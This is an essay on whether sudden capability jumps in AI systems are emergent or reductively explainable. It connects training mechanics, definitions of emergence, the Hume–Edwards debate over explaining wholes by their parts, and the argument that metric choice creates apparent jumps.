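# Emergence and reductive explanation of sudden capability changes in AI systems

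## The question and the terms needed to ask it

In artificial intelligence, emergence usually means that a system has an ability or behaviour that no programmer put there. Reductive explanation is the attempt to explain a system's behaviour by its parts, their properties and their interactions. An AI system sometimes gains an ability, or starts to behave differently, over a short stretch of training or a modest increase in size, without any single operation that accounts for the change. This happens even though AI systems seem easy to explain reductively, since they run on computers and an engineer can in principle record every operation.

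The puzzle is easiest to see in training. A training run makes a finite series of small changes to a model's numbers, and a known rule determines each change from the current numbers and the incoming data. Suppose a model fails at a task when its developers save a copy on Monday, but succeeds when they save another on Tuesday, several thousand changes later. The rule, the numbers and the data completely explain each change. But nobody can say which change gave the model its ability, and the question may have no answer. A stepwise explanation accounts for the changes one at a time. Whether it also explains the ability is a version of an old philosophical dispute over the Hume–Edwards principle, the claim that explaining every member of a collection explains the collection.

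### Training a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. Havlík (2025) points out in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that without this nonlinearity, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The weights start out random. Programmers specify how the network learns, but the weights it learns depend on the data. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, the billions or trillions of weights in a finished language model still look random to anyone who inspects them.

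A language model is a network that learns from text by next-token prediction. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each position the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how badly it does. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N it is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁),

the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one in a hundred the loss is 4.6. Lower is better. (Another name for the same quantity is log-perplexity.)

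In one training step the computer takes a batch of text, works out the loss on it, and then works out the gradient, which states for every weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose. It then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η · gₜ

Here θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, gₜ for the gradient, and η for a small number that sets the size of the update. Optimisers used in practice also track quantities such as running averages of past gradients, but their update rules are still explicit. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in the run. The seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data.

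It follows from the rule that the final weights are the sum of the starting weights and every update. But the ability can't be divided into separate contributions from each update in the same way. Suppose a network has two weights, both 0.1, and its output is their product, 0.01. An update that raises one weight to 1 lifts the output to 0.1, a gain of 0.09. A second update that raises the other weight to 1 lifts the output to 1, a gain of 0.9. Reversing the order of the updates swaps their gains, so how much each one contributes depends on whether the other has already been made.

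Real training is more complicated than this, because each gradient depends on the weights produced by earlier updates, so changing an early update changes the later ones too. Havlík cites an experiment by Summers and Dinneen (2021) in which changing a single starting weight by 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as redrawing all the starting weights at random. An ability can also change abruptly without an abrupt change in the updates. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), a small language model abruptly acquired multi-character words, and the paper treats this as a change that smooth updates across the whole network can produce.

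### From predicting text to acting

Most large language models are transformers, a type of network whose layers contain attention heads. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, it can move information about a name at the start of a sentence to a pronoun near the end. To generate text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a program picks one and appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text.

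Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, remark that many people were surprised by how much models learn from next-token prediction, including syntax, computer code and factual recall. Developers usually train models further after this stage. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, some procedure scores them, and the updates make high-scoring behavior more likely.

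The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as something that performs actions, observes their effects and uses that feedback to adapt what it does. A language model becomes an agent with the help of a harness, which is ordinary program code that assembles the prompts, calls tools such as a web browser, tracks the state of the task and sends the results back to the model. The harness repeats the cycle of reasoning, acting and observing without a person steering each turn. An agentic episode is one attempt at a task by an agent, including all its actions and the responses to them.

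### Three senses of "emergent"

Philosophers generally use "emergence" to mean a combination of dependence and autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* gives the example of a tornado, which depends at every moment on the dust and air that compose it, yet people can understand tornadoes quite well without knowing any particle physics. Writers on AI use the word for at least three different things, and an argument that establishes one of them is often mistaken for an argument about another.

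*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. This is the most common sense of the term in machine learning. The usual example is three-digit addition. In the figures that Krakauer and colleagues repeat, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8% and one with 175 billion got 80%. A jump is a large change in a measured ability over a small change in scale, training or time. The increase from 13 to 175 billion parameters is not so small, however, and some researchers argue that such jumps are only an effect of all-or-nothing scoring. Wei and colleagues add that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data may lower it.

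This definition describes a curve on a graph. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) points out that it leaves open what mechanism produces the curve. Krakauer and colleagues object to the usage for a related reason. They argue that emergence, as the sciences of complex systems use the term, requires a new and shorter description of the system that still predicts it, as fluid dynamics predicts a liquid without following its molecules. Emergence in this sense does not have to be abrupt.

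*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) defines a state of a whole system as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the rule that governs the parts, together with the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Its main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a live cell survives if two or three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly over the grid and throws off smaller patterns that travel away. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to run the rule. The pattern settles into a stable state after 1,103 steps.

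Bedau means "only by simulation" strictly, so even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection, made by the philosopher Jessica Wilson and others, that the definition describes a limit on what people can know rather than a feature of the system itself. A looser version is enough for neural networks and is the one used below. In this version, the property follows from the parts, but in practice nobody can derive it except by simulating them. Nobody has proved that a given trained network has no shortcut, and researchers sometimes find one.

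Strong emergence is a far bolder claim. The philosopher David Chalmers set it apart from the weak kind in a workshop text, *Varieties of Emergence* (2002), and again in a book chapter, *Strong and weak emergence* (2006). A phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness: a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains could still not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, nature needs further fundamental laws that connect the physical to the conscious. (He also uses "weak emergence" more loosely than Bedau, for whatever is unexpected given the lower-level principles.)

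An ability can be emergent in the sense of Wei and colleagues without being weakly emergent. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. Shallow models lack the ability and deeper ones can have it, so it fits Wei and colleagues' definition. But the shallow models' failure follows from their depth, so it can be worked out without simulating them. Conversely, the fate of the R pentomino is weakly emergent but does not fit Wei and colleagues' definition, because there are no smaller and larger models to compare.

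Three-digit addition is not strongly emergent. Although the ability is absent at 6 billion parameters and present at 175 billion, every answer the larger model gives can be calculated from its weights, the prompt and any random draws used to pick tokens, and so can its 80% accuracy. Chalmers lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour is deducible from the low-level facts, and CSET states that strong emergence does not apply to deep learning. Whether an AI system could be conscious is a separate question that no measured jump in ability helps to answer.

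Havlík's evidence is compatible with reductive explanation, although he argues that the abilities of language models are genuinely emergent and not reducible to the behaviour of individual components. He cites nonlinearity and extreme sensitivity to starting values, which weather systems also have, and he accepts that a network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. These points support weak emergence. They count only against explanations that treat the components one at a time, and a reductive explanation may also appeal to how the components interact.

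### Tracing, explaining and predicting

Tracing a process means recording its states and operations so completely that each state follows from the one before. For a training run, this is a matter of storage. A model with 175 billion weights, at two bytes each, needs 350 gigabytes per step, or 35 petabytes for a run of 100,000 steps, which is impractical but not conceptually difficult. Explaining the process means answering a question about why it went as it did, which requires identifying what made the difference. Predicting it means stating the outcome beforehand.

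A reader can have a complete trace and still have no explanation. Bedau concedes that derivations by simulation are "awash with accidental information", may be too detailed and unstructured for anyone to survey, and can hide a simpler account that would cover many systems at once. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, quoted by Havlík, likewise say that they understand the arithmetic each neuron performs but not why it leads to the behaviour they see. Questions about a jump are also usually contrastive, such as why this run gained the skill when a run with another seed did not. The log of the successful run is not enough to answer that question, because it contains nothing about the other run.

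A trace can't be used to predict anything either, because it exists only once the run is over. Bedau says that weakly emergent properties are predictable in principle, since anyone with the rule and the conditions can simulate the system. But simulating a training run exactly means carrying it out, so the simulation gives a prediction ahead of time only if it runs faster than the original.

Predictions without explanations are common. The loss of language models falls regularly with scale, and Wei and colleagues report that curves fitted to it hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Zhao (2026) cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* that such a scaling law may summarise what happens without giving a complete causal mechanism. Conversely, the layer requirement in the retrieval task explains why shallow transformers fail but doesn't predict whether a particular deep one will learn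 the task.

Wei and colleagues describe a case in which explanation and prediction both went wrong. The 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, when its prompt contained a single example. Its developers, who had access to all of its weights, suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame, and proposed a different design of similar size. PaLM, a later model with 540 billion parameters, beat chance on the test without that redesign.

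### One output, one training run, one agentic episode

The question whether explaining the steps explains the whole comes up at three levels, and the steps differ from level to level.

For a single output, the parts are the operations inside the network and, in a longer answer, the successive tokens. Multi-step tasks are one example, because one wrong step can make an otherwise correct answer wrong. Another example is in-context copying, where a model continues a sequence by finding an earlier occurrence of it in the same text. Several attention heads have to work together to do this.

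For a training run, the parts are the weight updates. In-context copying belongs here too, since a model acquires the skill during training. The best-understood case is a small network that learns modular addition, or clock arithmetic. It memorises its examples first and generalises only much later. Another case is fine-tuning on narrow data that changes a model's behaviour in general. OpenAI's experience with falling loss and unforeseen abilities is slightly different, because comparing models of different sizes means comparing several runs. No update in any of those runs turned the smaller model into the larger one, so even a complete list of updates provides at most half of what we need for the comparison.

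In an agentic episode, the parts are the agent's actions and its environment's responses. The case here is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The weights usually stay fixed during an episode. When they do, any change in the agent's behavior partway through has to come from what has accumulated in its context, the tools and other agents it interacts with, or chance in the choice of tokens. Some of those parts lie outside the model, so a record of the model's computation alone would leave them out.

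## If every part is explained, is the whole explained?

Suppose someone has explained every update in a training run or every action in an agentic episode. Philosophers have argued for more than two centuries about whether explaining every part of something leaves anything to explain about the whole, mostly in debates about whether the universe needs a cause.

### Twenty particles and five travellers

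In Part IX of Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779), Demea gives a version of the cosmological argument, which infers God's existence from the existence of the world. He argues that everything has a cause. If the chain of causes goes back forever, each link has a cause but the chain as a whole still needs one, which he thinks only a being that exists by necessity could supply. Cleanthes answers that uniting parts into a whole is "an arbitrary act of the mind", like uniting several counties into one kingdom. If he had shown someone the cause of each of twenty particles of matter, he would think it unreasonable of them to ask for the cause of all twenty, because that "is sufficiently explained in explaining the cause of the parts."

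Paul Edwards supplied the other standard illustration in "The Cosmological Argument" (1959), in a passage that the philosophy blogger exapologist reproduces. Five people from the Arctic are standing on a street corner in New York. The first came because she disliked the cold. The second is her husband, who did not want to live without her, and the third is their small son. The fourth saw a newspaper advertisement for a television appearance, and the fifth is a private detective watching the fourth. Edwards thinks it would be absurd to ask, after hearing all this, why the group is in New York, because "there is no group over and above the five members."

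The inference is easier to examine in symbols. A conjunction joins several statements with "and", and the statements it joins are its conjuncts. Let p₁ … pₙ be facts about the members of a collection, and let e₁ … eₙ be their explanations. Then:

1. For each i from 1 to n, eᵢ explains pᵢ.
2. Therefore, e₁ … eₙ together explain the conjunction of p₁ … pₙ.

The conclusion is only about the conjunction. Explaining the conjunction explains a further fact about the whole only if that fact follows from the conjunction. Edwards is a little careless here. He begins with five people on the corner of Sixth Avenue and 50th Street, but his stories explain only why each of them came to New York. Five facts of the form "this person is in New York" don't imply that the five are on the same corner.

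Edwards's stories are also less separate than they look. The husband, the son and the detective are each there because of another member of the group, and only the cold and the advertisement are independent reasons. The question about the group sounds absurd partly because he has already told us how most of its members are connected.

Philosophers disagree about how general the principle needs to be. *Against the Cosmological Argument* claims that the principle misrepresents Hume's text on two counts. Exapologist suggests that Hume and Edwards need no general principle, only some cases in which explaining the parts explains the whole, and a reason to think that the universe is like those cases. In 1996, Joseph Campbell defended a weaker principle, that someone who has explained every member *might* thereby have explained the whole, unless there is evidence of a further explanation. Alexander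 Pruss (2009) discusses this principle at length in *Leibnizian Cosmological Arguments*.

### Chains with no first member

Pruss thinks even Campbell's version is false, and his counterexample is a cannonball that is at rest at noon, then flies, and lands at 12:01. Between noon and any moment of the flight there is always another moment, and the ball's position and speed then, together with the laws of physics and the surrounding conditions, explain its position and speed at the later one. So every state of the ball during the flight has an explanation, but none of these explanations includes the firing of the cannon. Pruss says it would be sophistry to claim that they explain the flight.

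A commenter on Pruss's blog objected that firing a cannon takes time, so if the cannon is still firing just after noon, the earliest states of the flight do need the firing to explain them. Pruss (2013) replied that the issue is whether the chain explains the flight, as Hume thinks it does. The example also works without an instantaneous firing. If we consider only the states after the ball leaves the barrel, each has an earlier one to explain it, but these explanations still leave out the cannon.

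An older example avoids the problem. Burke (1984), in *Hume and Edwards on 'Why Is There Something Rather Than Nothing?'*, imagines that a full-grown duck springs into existence on a table. There is a last moment at which the duck doesn't exist but no first moment at which it does, just as an object that begins to move has a last moment of rest but no first moment of motion. We can explain why the duck exists at any given moment of its existence, because it existed slightly earlier and healthy ducks normally survive for longer than that interval. But we still don't know why there is a duck on the table rather than no duck. Burke says that if God appeared and took responsibility, we would learn an explanation we had lacked.

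*The Hume–Edwards Principle* (Cain, 1995) uses the same kind of interval, containing every moment after time 0 up to and including time 1. Cain treats a process, such as a body's fall, as divisible into subprocesses of any size. He observes that school physics problems explain a projectile's path over an interval by gravity and the projectile's earlier trajectory. The cannonball's chain leaves out that earlier trajectory.

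William Rowe (1970) had already addressed the Hume–Edwards position in *Two criticisms of the cosmological argument*. His central point, as exapologist (2008) summarises it in *Notes on Rowe on the Cosmological Argument, Part One*, is that a series of dependent beings, each owing its existence to something else, could go back forever and still leave open why there have always been such beings rather than nothing.

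Burke turns this into an argument about logic. Let F be the fact that matter has always existed, and let E be the proposed explanation, that for every past time t matter existed at some time before t, and that matter is conserved. E logically implies F. But F combines two claims, that matter has not been absent the whole time (N) and that it has not been present for only some of the time (S). The conservation of matter explains S but not N, because it gives no reason why there should be any matter to conserve. So E implies the whole of F but explains only part of it. Burke has no proof that E fails to explain N, and admits that he relies mainly on the claim's plausibility, but the claim is very plausible.

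Pruss adds that infinite explanations of this kind lead to circular ones. Suppose that p₂ explains p₁, p₃ explains p₂, and so on forever. Let r be the conjunction of all the odd-numbered facts and q the conjunction of all the even-numbered ones. Some fact in q explains each fact in r, and vice versa. By the Hume–Edwards principle, q then explains r and r explains q. This is circular, so it doesn't explain either one. If Bob is at a party only because Jenny is, and Jenny is there only because Bob is, we still don't know why they are both there.

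Exapologist objects that the cannonball's flight calls for a further explanation only because the ball goes from rest to motion. Most naturalists believe that the universe never made a comparable transition. Pruss anticipates the objection by arguing that even if time had begun with the flight, so that there was no noon and no moment of rest, the chain would be no better as an explanation. Their disagreement matters a great deal for cosmology but not for machine learning, because all these examples need a chain that has no first member or that closes on itself.

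A training run, by contrast, has a finite number of updates, and no further update fits between two consecutive ones. Suppose the collection consists of the weights after each update, θ₁ … θ_T. To explain θ₁ we have to cite the starting weights θ₀, which are outside the collection, so the explanation can't leave out the beginning as the cannonball's does. The feedback in training doesn't make the explanation circular, because the weights at each step determine the gradient that changes them into the weights at the next step.

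The critics accept the principle, or something close to it, for cases like this. Burke agrees with Hume about the twenty particles. Pruss allows that the principle may be true of finite collections without circularity, since anyone who explains all twenty particles must cite a cause outside the twenty. In *A cosmological argument from the Hume-Edwards Principle*, Pruss (2022) says that all the effective counterexamples involve circles or infinite regresses, and he even tries using the principle to argue for a first cause. If the principle is necessarily true, and an infinite regress would make it false, then infinite regresses are impossible and there must be a first cause. He calls this "very odd indeed", since Hume and Edwards used the principle to oppose such arguments.

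Still, Pruss may be conceding too much. There are several ways to explain every member of a small, finite collection without explaining what we wanted to know.

### Coincidences and common causes

Suppose a hundred people from the Arctic are standing on Edwards's corner, and we can explain separately why each person is there. The philosopher Richard Gale, among others, objects that these explanations would miss the point, because we want to know why all hundred are there together. Pruss thinks they would still explain the group's presence, although not in the best possible way. They might omit the fact that a clever manipulator brought everyone there as extras for a film.

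The same problem can arise with five. If Edwards's travellers all came for one conference, an investigator who looks into each traveller separately might find that each bought a ticket after reading a different email. Every explanation would be true, but the investigator couldn't tell from these explanations alone whether the five shared a reason to travel or had unrelated ones. Cancelling the conference would have kept all five at home, whereas no single cancellation would have stopped five people with unrelated reasons to travel.

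A defender of the principle can fairly reply that a full explanation of each traveller would include the organiser, since a longer investigation would trace all five emails to the same person. But the investigator would still have to compare the explanations to notice that it is the same person.

A coincidence, by contrast, has no organiser. Owens (1992), in *Causes and Coincidences*, defines a coincidence as an event divisible into "components separately produced by independent causal factors". Crane (1996), reviewing the book, illustrates this with a story from Aristotle. A man eats spicy food and goes to a well to quench his thirst, and some brigands who happen to be there rob and kill him. The man's arrival and the brigands' arrival each have an explanation, but on Owens's view there is no causal explanation of their being there at the same time. Two events can be explained together only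 if one is necessary and sufficient for the other in the circumstances, or some third event is necessary and sufficient for both. If a brigand had given the man the spicy food to lure him to the well, the meeting would have had an explanation.

Owens therefore disagrees with Edwards even about finite collections. If five travellers are in New York for independent reasons, Edwards would say those reasons explain why the group is there, and Owens would say nothing does. Pruss sides with Edwards, at least for small groups. If one traveller is there to give a paper and another prefers New York's winter to the one at home, he thinks those reasons are likely to be a fine explanation of why both are there.

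Some of this is a disagreement about the word "explain", since all three could accept the same account of who travelled and why. Crane points out that whether an explanation is good depends partly on the interests of the person who wants it. For somebody who suspects a conspiracy, the independent reasons are a good answer because they show that there wasn't one.

However, events with a common cause can still be a coincidence, as Tamar Lando argued in *Coincidence and Common Cause* (2017). De Rizzo agrees in *Explaining coincidences* (2021) that this shows the traditional account is mistaken. For example, a power cut might keep one woman late at work and send her old schoolfriend out to buy candles. If the two then meet in the street, their meeting is a coincidence, even though the power cut is one reason both are there. In a training run, all updates share causes, such as the learning rule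 and the starting weights. So if two skills appear in the same week of training, their shared history does not by itself show that they have anything to do with each other.

### Arrangements and constraints

Many facts about a whole concern how its parts are arranged, and these facts are not up to us, though Cleanthes may be right that the boundaries between kingdoms are arbitrary. Suppose six letter tiles on a table spell LISTEN. Explaining where each tile came from does not explain the word, because the same tiles could have spelled SILENT.

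Here too, the defender can reply that the list of facts was too short. We should add that the L is in first place, the I in second place, and so on, and explain those facts as well. The longer list does entail that the tiles spell LISTEN. This rescues the principle, but shows that it depends heavily on what we count as a fact about a member. A list of the members may be enough if it includes their positions and relations, but not otherwise.

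In *Forms of Explanation* (1981), Alan Garfinkel describes a teacher who sets the class's overall grade distribution before the final exam: one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because she wrote an original and thoughtful exam. The quality of each student's work can also explain the other 49 grades. But it doesn't explain why there is exactly one A, since there would still have been only one if every student had written a better exam.

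The teacher's decision explains the distribution of grades by constraining the whole class. Each individual explanation can include this constraint. For example, Mary got the A because she wrote the best exam and the teacher was giving an A only to the best exam. If all fifty explanations include the constraint, together they explain the distribution. But an observer who compared each exam with its grade could find a plausible reason for every grade without suspecting a quota.

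### Why this rather than that?

Demea asks why the universe has had this chain of causes, "and not any other succession, or no succession at all". Cleanthes replies that the whole needs no cause beyond the causes of its parts, but he does not address those alternatives.

Garfinkel's best-known example of a contrastive question is a joke about the bank robber Willie Sutton. A priest asks Sutton why he robs banks, and Sutton says that's where the money is. The priest wants to know why Sutton robs banks rather than living honestly, but Sutton's answer, though true, explains why he robs banks rather than, say, sweet shops.

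Bas van Fraassen made this precise in *The Scientific Image* (1980). On his account, a why-question has three parts: a topic, which is the fact to explain; a contrast class, which contains the topic and its alternatives; and a relevance relation, which fixes what kind of reason would count. A good answer gives a reason that favours the topic over the alternatives. He applies this to a stock example about paresis, a late complication of syphilis that develops only in people whose syphilis goes untreated, and in only a minority of those. If the mayor has paresis, his untreated syphilis explains why he has it and his healthy neighbours don't, but not why he has it and other people with untreated syphilis don't. For all the doctors know, there is no answer to the second question.

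Explaining the members of a collection can fail in the same way. Each eᵢ may explain why pᵢ happened rather than not, given what came before, without answering a question about the whole that has a different contrast, such as why one training run learned a skill when another did not. We can't answer that question from the log of one run. Such questions are much easier to investigate in machine learning than they were in theology, because Demea had no second universe to look at, while an engineer who can afford it can train another network with a different seed.

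### A square peg and a round hole

Hilary Putnam's essay "Philosophy and Our Mental Life" (1975) gives an example of an explanation that is complete but not much use. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch high. The task is to explain why a cubical peg fifteen-sixteenths of an inch high passes through the square hole but not the round one.

We could treat the peg and the board as collections of elementary particles, compute all the possible trajectories of the peg, and deduce from the laws of physics that none of them takes it through the round hole. Putnam thinks this deduction is either a terrible explanation or not an explanation at all. The good explanation is that the board and the peg are rigid and the peg is too big for the round hole. (A square with sides of 15/16 of an inch has a diagonal of about 1.33 inches.) This explanation would be just as good if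 the peg were steel instead of wood, or if its particles were in slightly different positions.

The particle deduction includes every interaction and entails the right result, so it avoids the problem with the letter tiles. Putnam objects that it hides the two facts that matter, rigidity and size, among a huge number of irrelevant ones.

Elliott Sober replied in 1999 that the particle account is still an explanation, even if it contains more detail than we want. Science values both depth and generality, he argued, and a preference for one over the other may depend more on us than on the peg. He seems right that the length of an explanation doesn't disqualify it. But someone who had only the particle deduction would have to redo it to predict what a slightly smaller peg would do, while someone who knows about the diagonal could answer immediately. This is a serious drawback for anyone who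 wants to predict or change what a system does.

### From the whole back to its parts

The converse of the Hume–Edwards principle is the distribution principle, which holds that whatever explains a conjunction explains each of its conjuncts. Peter van Inwagen relied on it in an argument against the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that every fact has an explanation. He argues that a necessary fact can't explain the conjunction of all contingent facts (facts that could have been otherwise), because whatever follows from a necessary fact is itself necessary. But if a contingent fact explains the conjunction, that fact is also one of the conjuncts, so by the distribution principle it explains itself.

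Pruss (2019), in *Explaining conjunctions and conjuncts*, offers a counterexample. Alice chairs a department whose only other member is Bob, and she asks the IT staff to run antivirus software on both their computers. The software deletes a virus from Alice's computer and finds none on Bob's. Her order explains why both computers are now free of viruses, since it ensured that they would be, but it does not explain this for each computer. (Pruss names Alice's computer as the exception. The example works better with Bob's, which was clean already.)

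In a related case from Burke, Fred dies of a heart attack at his hundredth birthday party because the organisers brought in an old girlfriend and he became overexcited. This may satisfactorily explain why Fred died at his hundredth birthday party. His death there implies that he lived to be 100, but the girlfriend's presence doesn't explain that.

In *On 'A New Cosmological Argument'*, Graham Oppy defends the more modest claim that if a conjunction has an explanation, then each conjunct has *some* explanation, though perhaps a different one. He asks how anything could explain why both P and Q are true if nothing explained why P is true. The antivirus case does not refute this, because there is presumably some other reason why Bob's computer had no virus. Oppy also accepts that an explanation of P and an explanation of Q need not add up to an explanation of P and Q together, so he does not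 side with Hume on the original question.

If the distribution principle is false, one can explain the whole without explaining the parts, and vice versa. For example, one can give a good explanation of why a network can add without explaining why each of its weights has its particular value.

### Three tests

For a finite process, then, there is no general answer to whether explaining the steps explains the result. It depends on what the explanations include and on what we want to know. Three questions help to settle it in a particular case:

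1. Do the explanations of the parts, taken together, entail the fact about the whole?
2. Do they include the interactions between the parts?
3. Do they answer the contrastive question that someone is asking?

The earlier example of a network whose output is the product of its two weights illustrates the tests. Either update alone would add 0.09 to the starting output of 0.01. Adding both separate effects to the starting output gives 0.19, but the output after both updates is 1. The separate effects fail the entailment test because they leave out the interaction between the weights, which multiply each other.

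With the multiplication included, the explanations entail the output and pass the first two tests. If a process involves chance, the facts must also include the outcomes of the random draws. A property that did not follow even from all the parts and their interactions would be strongly emergent. Entailment alone is not enough, however, because a set of facts can imply a result without giving a reason for it, as in Burke's argument about matter.

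The contrastive test needs evidence from outside the run. Suppose a second network with the same starting weights ends with an output of 0.1, and someone asks why the first did so much better. The second network's second weight never increased, and we have to look at that network to find this out.

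## Tasks of many steps, scored all or nothing

Stepwise explanation works best for tasks with a series of steps that must all be correct. Tests of such tasks often give no credit for a nearly correct answer, so a model can improve at every step for a long time while its score stays near zero, before the score rises sharply. Much of the early evidence for sudden abilities in language models comes from tests of this kind.

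### The first jumps

Wei and colleagues took many of their examples from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Its arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models and Google's LaMDA models scored close to zero on it over several orders of magnitude of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Scores then rose sharply, at about 2 × 10²² operations for GPT-3 (13 billion parameters) and about 10²³ for LaMDA (68 billion). GPT-3 needed 175 billion parameters for addition with four or five digits. The curves had much the same shape for unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet.

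These models are now several generations old, and whether language models can add three-digit numbers is no longer in question. Even at the time, performance didn't depend only on size. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion did about as well as chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better.

Wei and colleagues already suspected that the scoring was partly responsible, since a test that demands an exact match with a long answer may make gradual gains look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they also found that the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where there is no long answer to match, and all-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain why the intermediate steps get better.

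### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a task has L steps and a model succeeds only if every step does. Its chance of success is

P(success) = q₁ · q₂ · … · q_L,

where qᵢ is the chance that step i succeeds, given that all the earlier steps did. This is true of any process. If the steps are also independent and equally hard, each q is the same number p, and the formula becomes

P(success) = p^L.

For a task of ten steps it gives these values:

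| Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all ten succeed | Average number of failed steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A model that improves from 0.5 to 0.8 on each step makes fewer than half as many mistakes, but it still fails the whole task nine times out of ten. Most of the improvement on the whole task comes later, between 0.8 and 0.99. Someone who saw only the middle column would think that the model had suddenly learned the task, even though the last column shows its mistakes getting steadily rarer.

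We can try this on GPT-3's scores for three-digit addition, which were 1%, 8% and 80% at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters. If every answer has three digits and the model gets each digit right independently, the chance of getting a single digit right is the cube root of the score, or about 22%, 43% and 93%. This is only a rough calculation, because many of the sums have four digits. For each tenfold increase in size, the whole-answer score rises about three times as fast above 13 billion parameters as below it, while the single-digit figure rises a little more slowly above 13 billion. Scoring single digits therefore removes the jump without any change in how well the models add.

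How much one step contributes depends on the others, as with the two weights whose product was a network's output. Raising one step's chance of success from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.001 to the chance of completing the task if the other nine steps are at 0.5, but 0.5 if they are already perfect. This is joint dependence, in which an effect needs several parts together and no part produces it alone. The chances for the separate steps, their independence and the scoring rule together entail the score. We can also use them to answer a contrastive question, why the larger model beat the smaller one: it got more digits right. But they don't explain why it got more digits right.

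### Scoring the same answers differently

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned this into a general challenge to the claims about emergence. They began with the observation that loss falls smoothly as models grow. For illustration, they assumed that the loss per token follows a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c positive and α negative.

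Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that probability is exp(−loss(N)), which rises smoothly with N. If a test requires L correct tokens, the probability of passing is exp(−loss(N)) raised to the power L. Scores therefore rise later and more steeply when the answer is longer.

According to a footnote, the independence assumption "is not true", but the approximation still reproduces the shape of the published curves. But its estimates can be far from the actual accuracy. Suppose a model gets every digit right on half the questions, and each digit right with probability 0.6 on the other half. Its average accuracy per digit is 0.8, so the approximation gives 0.8⁵, or about 33%, for five-digit answers. The model actually gets 54% of them entirely right, because its mistakes are concentrated in the hard questions.

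The first experiment used the four publicly available GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues had them multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. When answers had four or five digits, accuracy jumped with scale. Then they scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. On this measure, the models improved smoothly with scale. Since the answers were the same, the difference can only have come from the scoring.

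They also checked whether the small models that scored zero could ever answer correctly. A model that gets each digit right with probability 0.2 will get a five-digit answer right about once in 3,000 attempts, so it will usually score zero on a test with a few hundred questions. With many more questions, all four models did better than chance, and their accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the formula predicts.

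For most of BIG-Bench, the researchers had access only to published scores. At most five of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics showed possible signs of emergence. Exact string match and multiple-choice grade accounted for more than 92% of the cases in a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model puts the most probability on the correct option and 0 otherwise. The 92% figure would be weaker evidence if most of the benchmark's results used those two metrics anyway. A more direct test used LaMDA, whose outputs were available. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the researchers used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options.

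Schaeffer and colleagues add that a search through so many results will find some jumps by luck. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and say that this makes around a million combinations. (It makes 88,000, which is still plenty.)

In the last experiments of "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", the researchers deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted an image as reconstructed only if its error was below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the larger networks suddenly appeared able to reconstruct images. They did the same with networks that classify handwritten characters, counting a success only when a network classified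 every character in a group correctly.

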